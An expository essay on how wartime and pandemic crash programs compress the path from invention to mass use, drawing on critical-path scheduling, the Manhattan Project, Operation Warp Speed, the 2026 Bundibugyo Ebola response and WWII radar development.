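# How far emergency mobilization shortens the time from invention to mass deployment

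## The stages between an invention and its mass use

A crash program is an effort to which a government gives nearly unlimited money and first claim on people and materials, in order to get one thing as soon as possible. The best-known examples come from the Second World War, when the United States and its allies hurried to field radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. The Covid-19 vaccine effort of 2020 is a more recent example. Officials have since proposed the wartime model for problems as different as clean energy and artificial intelligence, as the economists Gross and Sampat note in *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (2020). These appeals rest on the belief that enough money and urgency can compress a decade of work into a year or two. How far that is true depends on the stage of the work, because money speeds some of the stages between an invention and its mass use much more than others.

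Irvin Stewart, who wrote the administrative history of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), wrote that an idea normally took several years to reach the battlefield. James Phinney Baxter's 1946 history of OSRD's work lists the many steps that fill those years, from primary research through trial production to maintenance and the development of tactics. Six stages are enough to describe the process for most inventions, including civilian ones.

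In the first stage, someone establishes a working principle by showing, usually in a laboratory, that an effect is real. Engineers then know what is worth building but little about how to build it. In December 1942 physicists in Chicago ran the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Gross and Sampat report that the experimental pile would have had to run for 70,000 years to yield enough plutonium for a bomb. The next stage closes such gaps by producing a usable design, which gives testers something that people other than the inventor can make and operate.

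Testing provides evidence that the article works in its users' hands and gives the designers a list of faults. It requires some small-scale production, since OSRD's field trials used anything from a single radar set to thousands of rockets. Careless testing can lose time. Military testers without expert help often misused a new device or drew the wrong conclusion about it, and OSRD eventually sent scientists into the field with its equipment.

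Then somebody has to build the plant and make the tools. A new plant does not reach full output at once. During the production ramp, workers and engineers find out why the line makes less than it should, and deliveries climb towards the plant's capacity. Distribution and training come last, and planners easily forget them. Radar sets had to be installed in ships and aircraft, and crews had to learn to run and repair them. OSRD staff at the front and at bases worked out operating procedures and tactics that could not have been developed in a laboratory.

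The stages do not always run in order. Engineers may have to redesign an invention because of faults found after testing, and sometimes after production has begun. But later stages still depend on earlier ones, and those dependencies determine how much time a government can save.

### The critical path

Some stages have to wait for others, and some can run side by side. The longest chain of steps that must follow one another is the critical path, and it sets the shortest possible total time. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, gave the standard way of finding it, which they had developed for the chemical company Du Pont. They drew a project as a network of jobs that run between numbered events. An event can happen only when the last of the jobs leading to it is complete. So if t(i) is the earliest time of event i, and y(i,j) is the duration of the job from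 i to j, then

t(j) = max [t(i) + y(i,j)],

where the maximum runs over all the jobs that end at j. Working forward from zero gives the earliest finish for the whole project. Working backward from that finish gives the latest time at which each job can end without delaying everything. A job with no time to spare is critical. The others have what Kelley and Walker called float.

Suppose an invented device needs 10 months of design, 12 months of testing, 18 months to build a plant and 8 months to ramp up production. If each stage waits for the one before, reaching mass production takes 10 + 12 + 18 + 8 = 48 months. If plant construction starts on the first day, alongside design, each stage still takes as long as before, but the total falls to max(10 + 12, 18) + 8 = 30 months, because the ramp-up can begin once testing is finished and the plant is built.

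The plant in this second schedule is ready four months before anyone can use it. A government that pays double to finish it in 12 months instead of 18 still waits 30 months for the device. The same money would have saved six months under the first schedule, where the plant was on the critical path.

Shortening the right stage also has limits. Suppose the testers halve their time, from 12 months to 6. Design and testing now take 16 months together, so the 18-month plant becomes the longer branch, and the total falls by only four months, to 26. Kelley and Walker found that this happens generally. As planners compress a schedule, more jobs become critical, and each further month saved costs more. Every job also has a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take however many workers and machines are added.

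The compression ratio is the time the work would take at the ordinary pace and in the ordinary order, divided by the time it takes in the emergency. In the example, it is 48/30, or 1.6. The residual lag is the time left once money has shortened everything it can. If money could not shorten design or testing in the example, but could somehow shrink the ramp to nothing, the residual lag would be 22 months, and no budget would push the ratio above 48/22, or about 2.2.

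Du Pont's first live trial of the method suggests that intuition can be badly wrong about which jobs are critical. Six engineers planned the construction of a $10 million chemical plant as 393 separate jobs, while the company's usual schedulers made their own plan. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical. Of 156 design and delivery items, seven were critical, and the usual schedulers had missed three of them. The team calculated that the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, or four months early for 1 percent more in variable direct cost. Kelley and Walker thought a manager without such a plan would protest that saving four months was impossible, then quote an enormous price and speed up every job. The four-month saving was only a calculation, however, because Du Pont did not run the project by the team's schedule.

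The critical path method has two limits when applied to inventions. First, Kelley and Walker's original version accounted for the technical order of jobs but not for shortages. In one case, a schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and adjusting it to fit lengthened the critical path by about 20 percent. Second, and more important, builders know roughly how long it takes to pour a foundation, but nobody knows how long a research problem will take. Kelley and Walker conceded that they had no satisfactory measure of which jobs are critical when durations are uncertain. The head of a crash program usually can't tell in advance which stage will hold up the rest, so spending on every stage at once looks much more sensible there than on a construction site.

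### Where the clock starts

A ratio needs a start and an end date, and the choice of start can affect the result more than anything else. The start event, from which one counts, might be a discovery, a working device or a decision to fund. Penicillin has at least three candidates. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of the mould in 1928 and published in 1929. Gross and Sampat date the first purification, by Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford, to 1939. Florey went to the United States for help with production in 1941. One possible end point is the Normandy landings of June 1944. American agencies were trying to build up a sufficient supply of penicillin for the landings, according to *Alexander Fleming*, a medical history.

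The first Covid vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The candidate dates for their invention are even further apart. The review *mRNA vaccines in disease prevention and treatment* dates the discovery of mRNA to 1961 and the first protein made from laboratory-produced mRNA in living mice to 1990. According to *Affordable mRNA Novel Proteins, Recombinant Protein Conversions, and Biosimilars*, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman chemically modified mRNA in 2005 to make the body less likely to react against it. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus in January 2020, and US regulators authorized two vaccines that December.

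| Start event | Time to the end point |
|---|---|
| **Penicillin, to June 1944** | |
| Fleming's observation, 1928 | about 16 years |
| Purification at Oxford, 1939 | about 5 years |
| Florey's request for American help, 1941 | about 3 years |
| **Covid mRNA vaccines, to December 2020** | |
| Discovery of mRNA, 1961 | about 59 years |
| Protein made from mRNA in mice, 1990 | about 30 years |
| Modified mRNA, 2005 | about 15 years |
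| Sequence of the virus, January 2020 | 11 months |

Scientists' accounts of the vaccines' history differ in the same way. *mRNA Vaccine Development in the Fight Against Zoonotic Viral Diseases* traces the groundwork back about three decades, while *From Jenner to genomics* counts more than fifty years of basic science. These figures are compatible with each other and with the eleven months, since they describe the age of the underlying knowledge, while the eleven months is how long the work took once people had a target and a reason to hurry.

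The late start event is better for judging a crash program, because a government deserves neither credit nor blame for years in which it was not trying. But it makes the program look more effective than it was unless one also records how much was already finished on the first day. OSRD mostly used existing basic science, and James Conant, one of its leaders, recalled that there was no time for anything else. The historian David Edgerton goes further in an interview with Kahn (2020), *World War II offers lessons—and warnings—for the coronavirus fight*. He says that the combatants fought largely with pre-war technology, and that most of the new inventions took years to perfect and were not ready until near the end of the war. On his account, most wartime procurement went to more of what the services were already buying, which would put the start event for much of the equipment well before the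 war.

### First use and mass deployment

The end point needs to be defined just as carefully. First use is the day someone first uses the invention for its real purpose. Mass deployment is use on a large enough scale to change the outcome the invention was meant to affect. The two nearly coincide for an atomic bomb, because a handful of bombs is enough to change the outcome, but they can be years apart for a medicine.

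For penicillin, measuring only the time from invention to the first patient would leave out nearly all of the production problem. The first recorded patient, a policeman with an infection, received the drug in 1941. *Microbial Resistance Movements* reports that his doctors had too little for a full course and that he died. In 1942 American firms were making about 40 million units a month. Gross and Sampat, citing Baxter, give a figure of roughly a million units per patient, so a month's output would treat about 40 people. In June 1944 output reached 117.5 billion units, enough for about 117,000.

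The COVID-19 vaccines went faster, but there was still a gap between authorization and mass use. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the companies with authorized vaccines had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021. That was about a third of the 200 million they had contracted to deliver by the end of March, and enough for fewer than 32 million people at two doses each. Deployment also varied widely by country. In February 2021 Israel had given more than 78 doses per 100 inhabitants, while Pakistan, Bolivia and several other countries had given fewer than 0.1, according to *How Did We Get Here*. American planners have since set separate targets for developing a vaccine and supplying it in the next pandemic. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* lists them as a tested and reviewed vaccine within 100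 days, enough doses for the United States within 130 and enough for the world within 200.

### The missing peacetime comparison

Even when the start and end points are fixed, the numerator of the compression ratio is a guess, because nobody has seen how long the same penicillin program would have taken without a war. Gross and Sampat say that without a counterfactual, one cannot know for certain which features of the wartime effort were essential. They add that much of the evidence comes from participants, who may not have been objective.

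One substitute is the usual time for similar products. GAO estimates in one report that an ordinary vaccine takes about 10 years or longer to develop, and in another that it takes 10 to 15. Dividing those figures by the eleven months of 2020 gives a compression ratio between 11 and 16. That ratio almost certainly overstates what urgency achieved, because GAO's ten years begin with exploratory research, much of which the mRNA developers had already completed by January 2020. The ten years also end with a full licence, whereas the December 2020 decisions were emergency authorizations.

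An average over the famous crash programs also overstates what a government should expect from a new one, because people remember the programs that worked, above all the atomic bomb. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes OSRD as running many moonshots at once, and some of them did not produce results in time. The malaria drug chloroquine, for example, arrived too late for the war.

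Adding up the technical stages, as in the 48-month example, can also understate how much time an emergency saves, because it leaves out the delays between them. A decade passed between Fleming's paper and the purification of penicillin at Oxford, and had peace lasted longer, years more might have passed before someone was willing to pay for large-scale production.

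## Running stages in parallel and paying before the results are known

Much of the waiting in an ordinary development program is deliberate. Two vaccine companies told GAO that they normally complete the stages one at a time, partly to limit their financial risk. Each stage is expensive, especially the later ones, and its results help a company decide whether to pay for the next. If an early trial fails, the company can stop before paying for a large trial and a factory. Working this way takes longer, but in peacetime the savings are usually worth the delay.

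In an emergency, a government can save time in two ways. It can back several candidates at once, so that if one fails, others are already in development. It can also overlap the stages of a single candidate, for example by building the factory during the trials. Both are forms of parallel development. Overlapping usually requires at-risk investment, which is money spent on a later stage before anyone knows from the earlier one whether it will be needed.

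### Several candidates at once

Suppose that each candidate works with probability p, and that one candidate's failure has no bearing on another's. All N candidates then fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each candidate has a 30 percent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of six tried in parallel succeeds is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 percent. A developer who tried such candidates one after another, at a year each, would wait 3.3 years on average for a success. Each added candidate helps less than the one before. The second raises the chance of at least one success by 21 percentage points, and the sixth raises it by only 5.

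Real candidates are rarely independent. Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, backed six, and GAO notes that all of them trained the immune system to recognize the same target, the spike protein on the surface of the virus. If that had been the wrong target, all six would have failed. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that the spike was the right target, and each candidate's overall chance of success was still 0.3. Each would then have a 0.375 chance if the spike was right and none if it was wrong. The chance of at least one success falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.625^6), or about 75 percent, and adding more candidates with the same target could not raise it above 80 percent.

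The program's officials did spread the risk across delivery methods, or platforms, by choosing two candidates on each of three. Moderna and Pfizer/BioNTech used mRNA, Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein, and Novavax and Sanofi/GSK used the purified protein. GAO describes the first two platforms as new to licensed vaccines but quick to adapt, and the protein platform as proven. If two candidates on the same platform always succeeded or failed together, the six candidates would count as only three, and the 88 percent would drop to 66 percent.

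Three of the six vaccines were available in the United States by January 2022, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022). Novavax's was not among them. In early February 2021, the company had a large trial under way but had not finished scaling up its manufacturing process and proving it reliable. A government choosing a portfolio therefore has to consider which candidates might be hard to make, as well as which might not work.

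### When an early factory pays

The case for at-risk investment comes down to a short sum. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, and that building it before the trial results are in would deliver the product six months sooner. The candidate has a 0.3 chance of success. If it succeeds, the government would have had to pay for the plant anyway, so building early costs almost nothing extra and gains six months. If it fails, the government has wasted $1 billion. Let V be the value of having the product one month sooner, in billions of dollars. Building early pays if

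0.3 × 6V > 0.7 × 1,

that is, if a month is worth more than about $0.39 billion. More generally, for a plant that costs C and saves m months, the threshold is (1 − p)C / (pm). US output in 2020 was about $21 trillion, or $1.75 trillion a month, so the threshold is around 0.02 percent of a month's output. Even a candidate with a one-in-ten chance would need a month to be worth only $1.5 billion.

The last plant in a large portfolio is harder to justify. If one successful product is enough, the sixth candidate's plant matters only when that candidate works and the other five all fail, which happens about 5 percent of the time. Each month saved must then be worth about $3.1 billion to justify building the plant. That is still small compared with the monthly cost of a pandemic, and the figure is too high if one plant cannot supply everybody or if a plant built for a failed candidate can switch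 to a successful one. But the calculation leaves out the engineers and equipment that a sixth plant needs. If those are scarce, building it may delay the other five.

### Several routes to the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, ran stages in parallel and paid for work before its results were known. A bomb needed either plutonium, made in a reactor, or uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. In May 1942 James Conant and the other scientists directing the work had five possible methods. Three separated the uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, pushing the gas through a porous barrier, or bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets. The other two made plutonium in reactors built with either graphite or heavy water. According to *The New World*, the official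 history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, nobody could tell which method would be fastest, and Conant feared they might unknowingly drop the fastest one while Germany pressed ahead. He estimated that pursuing all five would cost about $500 million.

The project's managers gave up on the centrifuge within months and kept heavy water as a small reserve. They built full-scale plants for the other three methods long before they knew whether any of them would work. In January 1943 they chose a site at Hanford, Washington, for the plutonium reactors. According to Henry Smyth's official 1945 account, chemists had by then purified only about half a milligram of plutonium. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, construction crews put up the gaseous diffusion plant while chemists were still looking for a barrier that would neither corrode nor clog.

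Each method then ran into trouble. The first magnets at Oak Ridge short-circuited, and the manufacturer had to rebuild them. The barrier was still causing problems in 1944. The first large Hanford reactor lost power soon after it started that September, because a by-product of the reaction was absorbing neutrons. Operators could overcome this only because Du Pont's engineers had put in more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for.

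The uranium methods were more useful together than separately. In June 1944 Leslie Groves, the general in charge, ordered a plant for another method, thermal diffusion, which could enrich uranium only slightly. In 1945 the managers ran the uranium plants in series, feeding slightly enriched material from one into the next. The formula for independent candidates leaves out this benefit because it counts a partly successful candidate as a failure.

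The project tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima three weeks later. Hewlett and Anderson put the total cost at about $1.9 billion, nearly four times Conant's estimate, with almost three-quarters of it spent on the three big plants. The uranium plants had produced only enough for a single bomb by August 1945, so the plutonium route was not redundant even though both worked. The methods that were quickest in the emergency were not always worth keeping. The government had shut down nearly all of the magnetic plant by the end of 1946 because the gas plant was much cheaper to run. Even with the parallel work, the test came two years and seven months after the first chain reaction in Chicago.

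### Operation Warp Speed

Vaccine makers in 2020 started from a better position because their platforms already existed. The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between its health and defense departments. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. By the end of 2020, the departments had committed about $13 billion.

GAO reports three criteria for choosing vaccine candidates. Developers needed good laboratory or early human data. They had to be able, with federal help, to start large trials between July and November 2020 and deliver results by mid-2021. They also had to show that they could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Officials were therefore selecting for total time through both trials and manufacturing, so a promising vaccine that would be slow to make did not qualify. None of the three platforms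 required growing the coronavirus itself, which saved time and avoided a safety problem.

The companies then overlapped their tests. Human vaccine trials normally have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers, phase 2 looks at dosing and common side effects in up to several hundred people, and phase 3 measures protection in a much larger group. At least half of the companies began phase 1 before finishing some of their animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the human trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines on the same platform. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies on its platform and saw no need for another. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1.

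Much of the time saved came from shortening the gaps between trials. One company told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but that in 2020 the review took three weeks. Each of the six companies still ran the early phases, collecting safety and antibody data from a small group before giving its vaccine to thousands of people.

One company decided that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it chose one that volunteers tolerated and that seemed most likely to work. It accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. This matters when bulk vaccine is scarce, because a factory can protect twice as many people if half the dose works equally well.

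Large-scale manufacturing began during the trials, and five of the six companies had started it by January 2021. In some cases the government carried the financial risk, but Pfizer financed its own development and would be paid for a $1.95 billion federal order of 100 million doses only if regulators authorized the vaccine. Either way, doses were ready when regulators made their decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, and nurses gave the first injections three days later.

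### The waits that remained

The phase 3 trials were hard to speed up because the researchers had to wait for people to fall ill. Pfizer and Moderna both began theirs on 27 July 2020. Pfizer's researchers gave about 43,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo and counted how many in each group caught Covid-19 in daily life. Their estimate of 95 percent efficacy was based on 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group.

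The length of such a wait depends on the size of the trial and the state of the epidemic. If n people take part, half of them on placebo, a fraction r of unprotected people fall ill each month and the vaccine has efficacy E, the trial will produce about

n × r × (2 − E) / 2

cases a month. With 40,000 people, a monthly rate of 0.5 percent and an efficacy of 95 percent, that is 105 cases, so 170 would take a little over seven weeks. Money can double the number of volunteers and halve the wait. But no sponsor controls r, and the trials finished quickly partly because the American epidemic got so much worse that autumn.

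More volunteers could not shorten the follow-up. The FDA wanted a median of two months of safety data after the final dose, and the two doses were three or four weeks apart. Even a trial that enrolled everyone on one day and immediately recorded the cases it needed would have taken 80 to 90 days. Pfizer's trial took 137 days from first injection to authorization. Regulators could shorten this minimum only by accepting less evidence, and they had already accepted less than the six months or more of follow-up that a full licence typically requires. They had some grounds for doing so because most side effects appear within six weeks.

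Manufacturing also caused delays. Most of the world's vaccine capacity was already in use, so companies had to build more or displace other products. They then had to transfer the technology, which means teaching a second plant to run the process and showing that its product matches the original. GAO listed this as a difficulty in November 2020, but many of the companies had completed it at their large plants by February 2021. There were also too few plants to fill and seal vials, and one factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had taken a week before the pandemic. The government sent army engineers to oversee new construction, gave 18 supply contracts legal priority and sped up visas for foreign technicians. It also lent two plants 16 defense staff to do quality control until they could hire their own.

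Those measures helped, but the program missed its production goal. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released about a fifth of the promised 300 million doses. By September the government had acquired over 673 million, according to GAO, enough to vaccinate the whole population.

Giving people the doses also took time. US officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had counted only about 2.8 million first doses by 30 December. A month later, clinics and pharmacies had given about 31 million of the 50 million doses delivered to them. For a few weeks, then, both a shortage of doses and delays in giving them slowed vaccination, and a larger factory would not have shortened those delays.

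### Could it have gone faster?

In March 2020 Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then expose them to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it. Such a trial needs far fewer people and produces infections within days. They argued that it could bring a vaccine forward by many months and save many lives, at a risk that young, healthy and well-informed volunteers could reasonably accept.

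A group of ethicists and vaccine researchers answered that November in *For now, it's unethical to use human challenge studies for SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*. Doctors had no reliable cure to offer a volunteer who became very ill, and nobody knew the long-term effects of infection. It was also unclear how much time a challenge study would save. Results in young adults might not hold for the elderly, and a small trial can't detect uncommon side effects. Researchers would first have to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and find a dose that reliably infected people.

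British researchers exposed the first of 36 young volunteers to the virus in March 2021. About half became infected and none fell seriously ill, so the danger to volunteers proved small, at least in a group of that size. But the preparation took too long for the trial to be of use, since mass vaccination had begun three months earlier. Supporters of challenge trials could fairly reply that a government willing to build factories at risk might also have prepared a challenge strain at risk, starting in early 2020. Even then, two months of safety follow-up would have remained unless the FDA had agreed to less. Challenge trials would save the most time in an epidemic with few natural infections, but natural infections were common in the autumn of 2020.

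The other proposal was to build much more capacity. The economists Michael Kremer, Alex Tabarrok and a large group of co-authors argued that governments should pay for factories directly instead of just ordering doses, because companies gain too little from producing faster. Suppose a government orders 600 million doses at a fixed price. A company can fill the order in twelve months with a plant that makes 50 million a month, or in six months with a plant twice that size. It earns the same revenue either way, so it has little reason to pay for the larger plant, even though the public would benefit greatly from getting the doses sooner.

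*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, published in *Science* in early 2021, estimated that capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year would bring worldwide vaccination forward by more than four months. It valued the extra capacity at $576 to $989 per course, when governments were paying $6 to $40.

One objection is that subsidizing more plants may only lengthen the wait for supplies if every existing plant is already waiting weeks for chemicals and bioreactor bags. GAO's account of the shortages supports this objection for the winter of 2020–21. The objection is weaker for spending in the spring of 2020, because suppliers would have had most of a year to expand. Extra capacity would have helped the United States for only a few months, because by late spring 2021 it had more vaccine than people were coming forward to take. Most of the benefit would have gone to poorer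 countries, which waited much longer for vaccine.

### The 100 Days Mission

Governments and health agencies have since tried to make the speed of 2020 routine and to improve on it. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine authorized for emergency use and ready for production at scale within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Modellers estimate that meeting this target for Covid-19 would have saved more than 8 million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*.

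A trial like those of 2020, with two doses and two months of follow-up, would use up 80 to 90 of the 100 days. The Mission therefore depends on work done before an outbreak, such as testing vaccine platforms and getting regulators to approve trial plans. A correlate of protection for each virus would also help. This is a measurement, such as an antibody level, that reliably predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected. Researchers could then take blood samples instead of waiting for infections.

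The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) concludes that the Mission's target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Across the 13 priority diseases it tracks, only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later trial phase since the previous edition. Funding is falling and comes mostly from one country. In August 2025 the US government cancelled 22 mRNA research projects with a listed value of $500 million, although the United States accounts for 72 percent of the mRNA candidates in clinical development. The secretariat is due to close in March 2027. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has built its next five-year plan around the Mission. When it launched the plan, it had secured only $1.1 billion of the $3.6 billion cost, according to Premium Times' *CEPI seeks $2.5bn to prevent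 future pandemic devastation*.

In May 2026 an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested these preparations. The Bundibugyo virus caused it, and no licensed vaccine existed for that virus. CEPI put more than $60 million into candidates on three platforms, and the vaccine alliance Gavi approved up to $40 million for production capacity before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work, according to Gavi's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*. By late August the portfolio had five candidates, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026).

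In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, Lurie and Kelland (2026) describe the early stages from inside CEPI. The first contracts went out within two weeks of the emergency declaration. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials of Oxford University's candidate. Researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. But no vaccine had been approved by day 100.

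A trial of whether Oxford's candidate prevents disease began on 30 November, more than six months after the emergency declaration. By then the Serum Institute had already made about 620,000 doses, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The delay was in testing. Going from the first volunteers to the efficacy trial took roughly four months, about as long as Moderna had needed in 2020.

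The trial enrols contacts of confirmed patients, so its pace depends on health workers finding those contacts. Lurie and Kelland judged contact tracing far too weak to support a vaccine rollout. Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that in December new cases were still appearing among people nobody had been monitoring. By then the disease had infected more than 12,000 people, and nobody could say when a vaccine would be available.

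## From laboratory device to working military equipment: radar and the proximity fuze

Radar crews needed much more training than nurses need for a new vaccine, which they can give in much the same way as an old one. The crews' commanders also had to learn how to act on the readings. Between 1935 and 1945 Britain and the United States fielded two generations of radar, as well as a shell fuze with a tiny radar inside. In each case the laboratory research took less time than the work that followed it.

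A radar set sends out bursts of radio waves and picks up the echoes. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, so an echo that returns after time t comes from a distance of ct/2. A delay of a thousandth of a second means 150 kilometres. Finding the direction is harder, because an antenna of width D gives a beam about 1.2λ/D radians wide, where λ is the wavelength. A narrow beam therefore needs either a very large antenna or very short waves. Before 1940 engineers could make waves a few centimetres long only at low power. The cavity magnetron made high power possible. It is a vacuum tube in which a magnet bends a stream of electrons past hollows in a copper block, and the hollows resonate and give off microwaves. According to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022), a magnetron the size of a bar of soap produced more than 10 kilowatts at a wavelength of 10 centimetres.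 At that wavelength, a dish 1.8 metres across gives a beam about 4 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of the US Navy's shipboard radar of 1940, the dish would have to be 27 metres across to give the same beam.

### Chain Home, 1935 to 1939

Britain built its first radar network without the magnetron. In early 1935 the country's only early warning of an air raid was a giant concrete mirror on the Romney marshes, which gathered the sound of engines. On 26 February Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins set up a receiver in a field near Daventry and picked up radio waves reflected from a Heyford bomber. They estimated that they followed it for about 8 miles, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015). The trial showed that reflected radio waves could reveal the presence of an aircraft, but the receiver could not determine its position.

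By May the two men were experimenting with a larger team at Orfordness on the east coast. The government bought nearby Bawdsey Manor for them in February 1936, according to Radar Museum's *The Birth of Radar and the Second World War*, and the station they built there became the first in a coastal network called Chain Home. The Royal Air Force (RAF) took it over in May 1937, 27 months after the Daventry trial. Warfare History Network reports that five stations were working by August 1938 and began operating around the clock in September, during the Munich crisis. When war broke out a year later, there were 21. Going from the trial to this network had taken four and a half years, about half of it spent getting the first station into service.

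The engineers saved time by settling for what they could already build. Chain Home used no new radio techniques, according to Radar Pages' *The Chain Home radar system*. Watson-Watt's rule was to give the military the third-best design, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. Before his team knew how aircraft reflect radio waves, it treated a bomber as a simple metal rod half a wavelength long, a theory it later dropped. The resulting system was crude. Low-flying aircraft could fly under the beam, so the RAF had to add a second type of station, Chain Home Low, in 1939.

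It is less clear that Chain Home was a crash program. The engineer B. T. Neale, in an article reprinted by Radar Pages, writes that it had top priority and "virtually unlimited finance". But according to Warfare History Network, funding lagged, and the Treasury's first production contracts were for 20 sets at £19,000 each, or £380,000 in total, a modest sum for a country that feared being bombed. Chain Home is therefore better evidence of what a small, well-run program can do in peacetime than of how fast a government can move. David Edgerton told Kahn that the combatants mostly fought with pre-war technology, and by 1940 Chain Home was part of it.

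### The reporting network

Operators and commanders learned their jobs while engineers were still building the radar chain. Bawdsey also served as a radar school, according to History Learning Site. The RAF began testing its reporting system in 1936 with fighters from Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London. Fandom's *Radar Coverage 1939-1940*, a volunteer-written history, says that pilots and controllers applied the lessons directly in the Battle of Britain. If the RAF had waited for the chain to be finished before working out how to use it, those trials could not have started until about 1939.

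In the finished system, radar stations telephoned their sightings to a filter room at the headquarters of Fighter Command. Neighbouring stations often gave different positions for the same raid, so the staff compared their reports and worked out a single track. They passed it to operations rooms, where controllers directed fighters by radio.

A slow reporting network would waste the warning from even the best radar. Suppose a station detects bombers 80 miles away, flying at 200 miles an hour. They will arrive in 24 minutes. If fighters need 15 minutes to take off and climb to the bombers' height, everyone between the radar operator and the pilot has nine minutes to report, filter and decide. A fast network let fighters wait on the ground until controllers needed them, and RAF Museum's *RADAR* says that this spared exhausted crews from flying continuous patrols.

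The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 shows what could happen without such a network. InfoAge, a museum on the site of a wartime army radar laboratory, recounts that an American radar set detected the approaching Japanese aircraft, but commanders failed to act on the warning. The centre meant to interpret radar reports was barely running, and the officer on duty assumed that the echo came from American bombers due that morning. The army had installed the equipment but had not finished training people to use it.

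### From the magnetron to the SCR-584

John Randall and Harry Boot built the cavity magnetron at the University of Birmingham. According to AirVectors, they were trying to develop microwave detectors in the autumn of 1939 and needed a source of microwaves to test them. Their magnetron first worked in February 1940. That September, a British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took one to the United States, hoping to trade British secrets for the use of American industry.

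The Americans set up a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise its purpose. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the laboratory began work on 10 November with about 20 scientists, several months before MIT had a final contract. By December the staff were testing a primitive radar set on a roof, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Radiation Laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and worked on more than 100 radar systems.

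Microwave radar took much longer to reach combat. British bombers first used it to map the ground below them in January 1943, and British patrol aircraft began hunting submarines with it that March, about three years after Randall and Boot's first success. The SCR-584, one of the Radiation Laboratory's most important designs, took longer still. This trailer-mounted radar followed an aircraft automatically and sent the aircraft's position to a computer, which aimed four anti-aircraft guns.

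| Stage of the SCR-584 | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Research, from the laboratory's opening to the first automatic tracking of an aircraft | November 1940 to May 1941 | 7 |
| Engineering, up to a demonstration of the complete system | May 1941 to April 1942 | 10 |
| Production, from the army's order for over 1,200 sets to the first delivery | April 1942 to May 1943 | 13 |
| Further testing, correction and deployment, up to first combat at Anzio in Italy | May 1943 to February 1944 | 9 |

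Research took 7 of the 39 months. The army placed its order the day after the April 1942 demonstration, but a factory could not copy the demonstration model. An army laboratory in New Jersey had to redesign it to military specifications, according to InfoAge.

Gross and Sampat, drawing on the historian Henry Guerlac, say that the Radiation Laboratory at first expected to hand over a rough working model and let a manufacturer do the rest. But few companies knew how to make microwave parts, and those that did were busy with other war work. Hundreds of subcontractors had to train engineers, design special tools and obtain test equipment, and some had to invent new ways of packing the parts. The laboratory responded by overlapping its work with the manufacturers' work. Manufacturers sent engineers to MIT to learn about a device and prepare the drawings, and in the later years these engineers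 often stayed with a project from start to finish.

Engineering work continued after the first delivery. A Signal Corps laboratory report from the summer of 1943, which InfoAge reproduces, schedules monthly tests of new sets from August to November, with time between them to correct faults. The army had hoped to field the radar in late 1943. Administrative problems contributed to the delay, and a more determined official might have shortened it by a few months. Skipping the tests might also have saved time, but it would have risked sending faulty sets to crews who had never used the radar.

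### What the first hand-built sets gained

The Radiation Laboratory could get a few sets into service early by building them itself. The army asked it for experimental aircraft radars in February 1941, three months after the laboratory opened. Building such small batches by hand became a regular part of its work, although industry always made most of the equipment.

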